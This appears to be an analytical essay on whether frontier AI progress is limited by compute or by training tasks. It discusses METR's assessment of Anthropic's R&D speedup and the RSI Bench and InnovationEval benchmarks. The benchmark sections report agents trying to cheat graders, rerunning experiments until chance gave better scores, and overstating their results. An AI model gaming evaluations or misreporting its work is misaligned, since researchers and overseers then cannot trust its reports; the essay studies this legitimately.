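Tasks become the limit earlier when returns to compute are weaker. With linear returns (λ = 1), harder tasks start to help more than extra compute once the system has solved half the suite. With square-root returns, this happens at a third. If the improvement rate grows with the logarithm of compute, as in the forum model, the effective λ is 1/ln(C/C_ref). At a million times the reference compute, λ is 0.07 and the threshold falls to 7% of the suite.

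### A grid of training runs

Developers can't observe these elasticities directly, but they can compare finished training runs. The next table shows the model's predictions for runs that differ in compute and suite ceiling. Capability starts at 1 and returns to compute are linear, so doubling the compute doubles the amount of training. One unit of compute gives r·t = 2.

| Training compute | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 200 | Ceiling 400 |
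|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 units | 36 | 43 | 48 |
| 4 units | 97 | 187 | 353 |
| 8 units | 100 | 200 | 400 |

Capability in the top row is limited by compute, since quadrupling the suite's ceiling makes almost no difference while doubling compute raises capability at least fivefold. Between the bottom two rows of the first column, the limit is tasks. Doubling compute there adds three points, while doubling the ceiling nearly doubles capability. A developer can move from one regime to the other quickly. With a ceiling of 100 and two units of compute, adding compute helps far more than raising the ceiling, but after compute has doubled once, adding more does almost nothing.

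A developer could also use the table as the design for an experiment, training copies of the same starting model on suites of several sizes, each with several compute budgets, and scoring every copy on the same unseen tasks. The smallest useful version has four runs: the present suite and budget, twice the compute, twice the suite, and both together. The fourth run is needed because the effect of increasing one input can depend on the level of the other. In the table, doubling the suite alone raises capability from 36 to 43, and doubling the compute alone raises it to 97. Doubling both raises it to 187, a gain more than twice the sum of the two separate gains.

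Several details could make the result misleading. The unseen tasks must include some that are too hard for the best copy, or scores will level off while the models are still improving. This is difficult at the frontier, where Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The developer also has to adjust the training settings for each budget, since Khatri and colleagues moved the ceiling of their curves just by changing batch size and numerical precision. Finally, "twice the suite" can mean twice as many tasks of the same difficulty, tasks in twice as many environments, or harder tasks. Only harder tasks raise S in the model, but He and colleagues found large benefits from new environments, so the experiment should vary these separately.

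If more compute keeps raising scores on the training tasks but not on unseen ones, the model is probably memorizing, and more varied tasks would help more than further training.

For outsiders to draw a conclusion, a developer would have to publish:

- the training compute of each run, separate from experiment and inference compute
- the number of tasks and of distinct environments in each suite, with some measure of their difficulty
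- the scores on unseen tasks, with repeated runs to show how much is noise
- the shares of training tasks that the model always passes, sometimes passes and always fails, at several points in the run
- yearly spending on tasks and on each kind of compute

The pass rates are the easiest item to provide, because the training software already records them. They would also help explain a plateau. If the model always passes a growing number of tasks, developers need harder ones, but if it always fails a large number, they may only need to add hints or allow more attempts per task, which use compute. A company that wants to keep its absolute figures secret could publish only the percentage gain from doubling each input and let an outside evaluator check it.

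Published experiments fill in parts of such a grid for small models. Khatri and colleagues varied compute on a fixed set of problems, and He and colleagues varied environments and tasks on a fixed budget. Zeng and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. After their model had leveled off, an hour of computing in new environments improved it more than 20 times as much as an hour on the old problems, so that run was clearly task-limited. He and colleagues found the opposite condition once their suite was large and varied. Adding more environments or tasks then barely changed the success rate, as in the top row of the table, although a model too small to benefit from more variety would give the same result. Neither study shows where the largest developers are on the grid.

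### What developers spend

Spending gives a less direct test. A developer that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to how much 1% more spending on it would speed up progress. If the suite ceiling rises in proportion to spending on tasks, the best ratio is

task spending / compute spending = [g/(S − g)] / λ.

With square-root returns, the developer should spend 22 cents on tasks for every dollar it spends on compute when it has solved 10% of the suite, $2 when it has solved half, and $8 when it has solved 80%. A rising share of spending on tasks would therefore be a sign that tasks are getting scarce.

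Barber and Denain compare $1 billion for environments with $19 billion for research compute, a ratio of about 5 cents per dollar. Taken literally, the formula then implies that developers have solved less than 3% of their suites, which is hard to believe. The formula doesn't account for harder tasks costing more to write, which makes the ceiling rise more slowly than spending. It also doesn't account for developers reusing tasks in later training runs, when they must pay for compute each time. The figures also come from two different companies, and the compute figure covers far more than training on tasks.

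The share could be low even during a shortage, because a developer can't buy good tasks that nobody can write. The trend in the share would be more informative than its level. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If one developer's training compute grew at that pace, the plan that He and colleagues derived from their curves would require about 37% more environments and 29% more tasks each year. At constant prices, task spending could then grow much more slowly than compute spending without any shortage. If task spending grew faster instead, the developer would be either paying more for each task or trying to relieve a shortage.

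### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked on it for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also gave the team metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

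Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

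That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

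METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR may therefore have seen something close to the data the grid requires, but the public doesn't know whether the supply of tasks was among the bottlenecks it examined.

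An earlier disclosure shows how much such details can matter. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put its research speedup at less than twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

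### Why did progress at Anthropic speed up?

Anthropic's acceleration means that either tasks were not its main limit or its supply of harder tasks grew much faster, but it doesn't show which. In a task-limited system, capability follows the suite ceiling. In the earlier example, where people raised the ceiling by four points a year, doubling the improvement rate r barely changed capability after 20 years. So if Anthropic had been task-limited throughout, better algorithms alone could not have doubled its pace. Its supply of harder tasks would also have had to grow about twice as fast. That could have happened, because AI agents can help build environments, and Greenblatt regards better environments as a normal part of past progress.

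In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report appeared, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist proposes a cause more closely related to tasks. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also did so once, in late 2025, but the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, its faster progress comes largely from a change in training method and need not keep accelerating as AI gets better at research. This would fit METR's lower figure for all developers, but METR had access to internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist did not.

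Experiment compute is another candidate, since METR's statement rules out only faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 · (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them about K times as much compute. Progress then rises K-fold, with 55% of the increase (in logarithms) due to labor and 45% due to compute. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a direct share of 44%. The exact split depends on how easily Anthropic could buy more compute or take it from other uses. One could also credit AI with the whole 80%, because the extra compute would have been less useful without it.

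The two ways of counting lead to different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that only labor has sped up. To double the pace of overall progress, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, since part of that progress comes from training compute. Labor would have to speed up by the square of this, or four to nine times, and Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas have also become harder to find. If experiment compute had instead grown in step with labor, labor would have to speed up only two to three times before the same adjustment for harder ideas. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported an average speedup of 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

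Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the pace of progress through more AI labor rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become the limit later. The argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because more compute then also contributed to the doubling.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

METR's study and two recent benchmarks address how much AI contributes to AI research, as does the comparison of 15% with 9% per index point. In the simplified model, that question concerns the improvement rate r, while whether tasks are running out concerns the unsolved share U. A company could have few or many useful tasks left, regardless of how good its AI is at research.

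*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) announced Scale AI's RSI Bench on December 2. The benchmark has 45 tasks from ten areas of AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model run more efficiently. In each task, an AI agent starts with a working baseline and has up to 12 hours on one H100 chip, or the equivalent, to improve it. The agent can check its progress as often as it likes, but a hidden test determines its score. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it scores 71%.

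The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". A perfect result is not always achievable, so the score doesn't mean that the best model is 30% as good as a human researcher. The score is also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

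RSI Bench fixes both the tasks and the compute budget, so it measures only one combination of the two. Scale could learn more by running the same tasks with 6, 24 and 48 chip-hours. If scores rose steeply with the budget, experiment compute would be limiting the agents. The reported failures suggest that compute often isn't the limit, since agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts.

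The way Scale built the benchmark is more relevant to the supply of tasks. Researchers submitted hundreds of proposals, of which 45 have been accepted so far and more are under review. Each accepted task had to pass eight checks, including one in which AI agents tried to cheat the grader. This suggests that good research tasks with reliable graders take a lot of work to produce, although a training task needn't meet the same standard as a benchmark task.

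Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a longer project and much more compute. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new method for the later stages of training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

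Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for time and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful their methods were. Since some of the compute went into these reruns, a larger compute budget alone might not have helped much.

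Newer models that had apparently memorized the SDPO paper still fell short of its result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. This is a single research problem, but it suggests that carrying out an idea was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one.

### What researchers say is scarce

Some of the Anthropic staff whom METR interviewed described a change in what holds them back. According to Brinsa, one said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a weak source because it is AI-written, quotes a third as "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". This sounds like the compute-limited regime, but a researcher short of experiment compute may work at a company that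 is also short of training tasks, and the missing ideas could include ideas for better kinds of environments. People who sell environments, such as McIntyre, say the scarce input is human expertise.

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into an environment but not generalize to the real world. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization. In the growth model, this failure would correspond to a low value of the transfer parameter θ, and adding more tasks of the same kinds would not fix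 it.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed out that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because its judgment is worse and it can't check its own work well enough. Tasks that train judgment might relieve this bottleneck, but they are among the hardest to grade.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, raised the possibility that the current method of training transformers with reinforcement learning on more and more environments is far from the best way to use a chip for learning. A limit set by the learning algorithm would differ from both regimes on the grid, because doubling the tasks, the compute or both would bring little improvement until somebody found a better algorithm.
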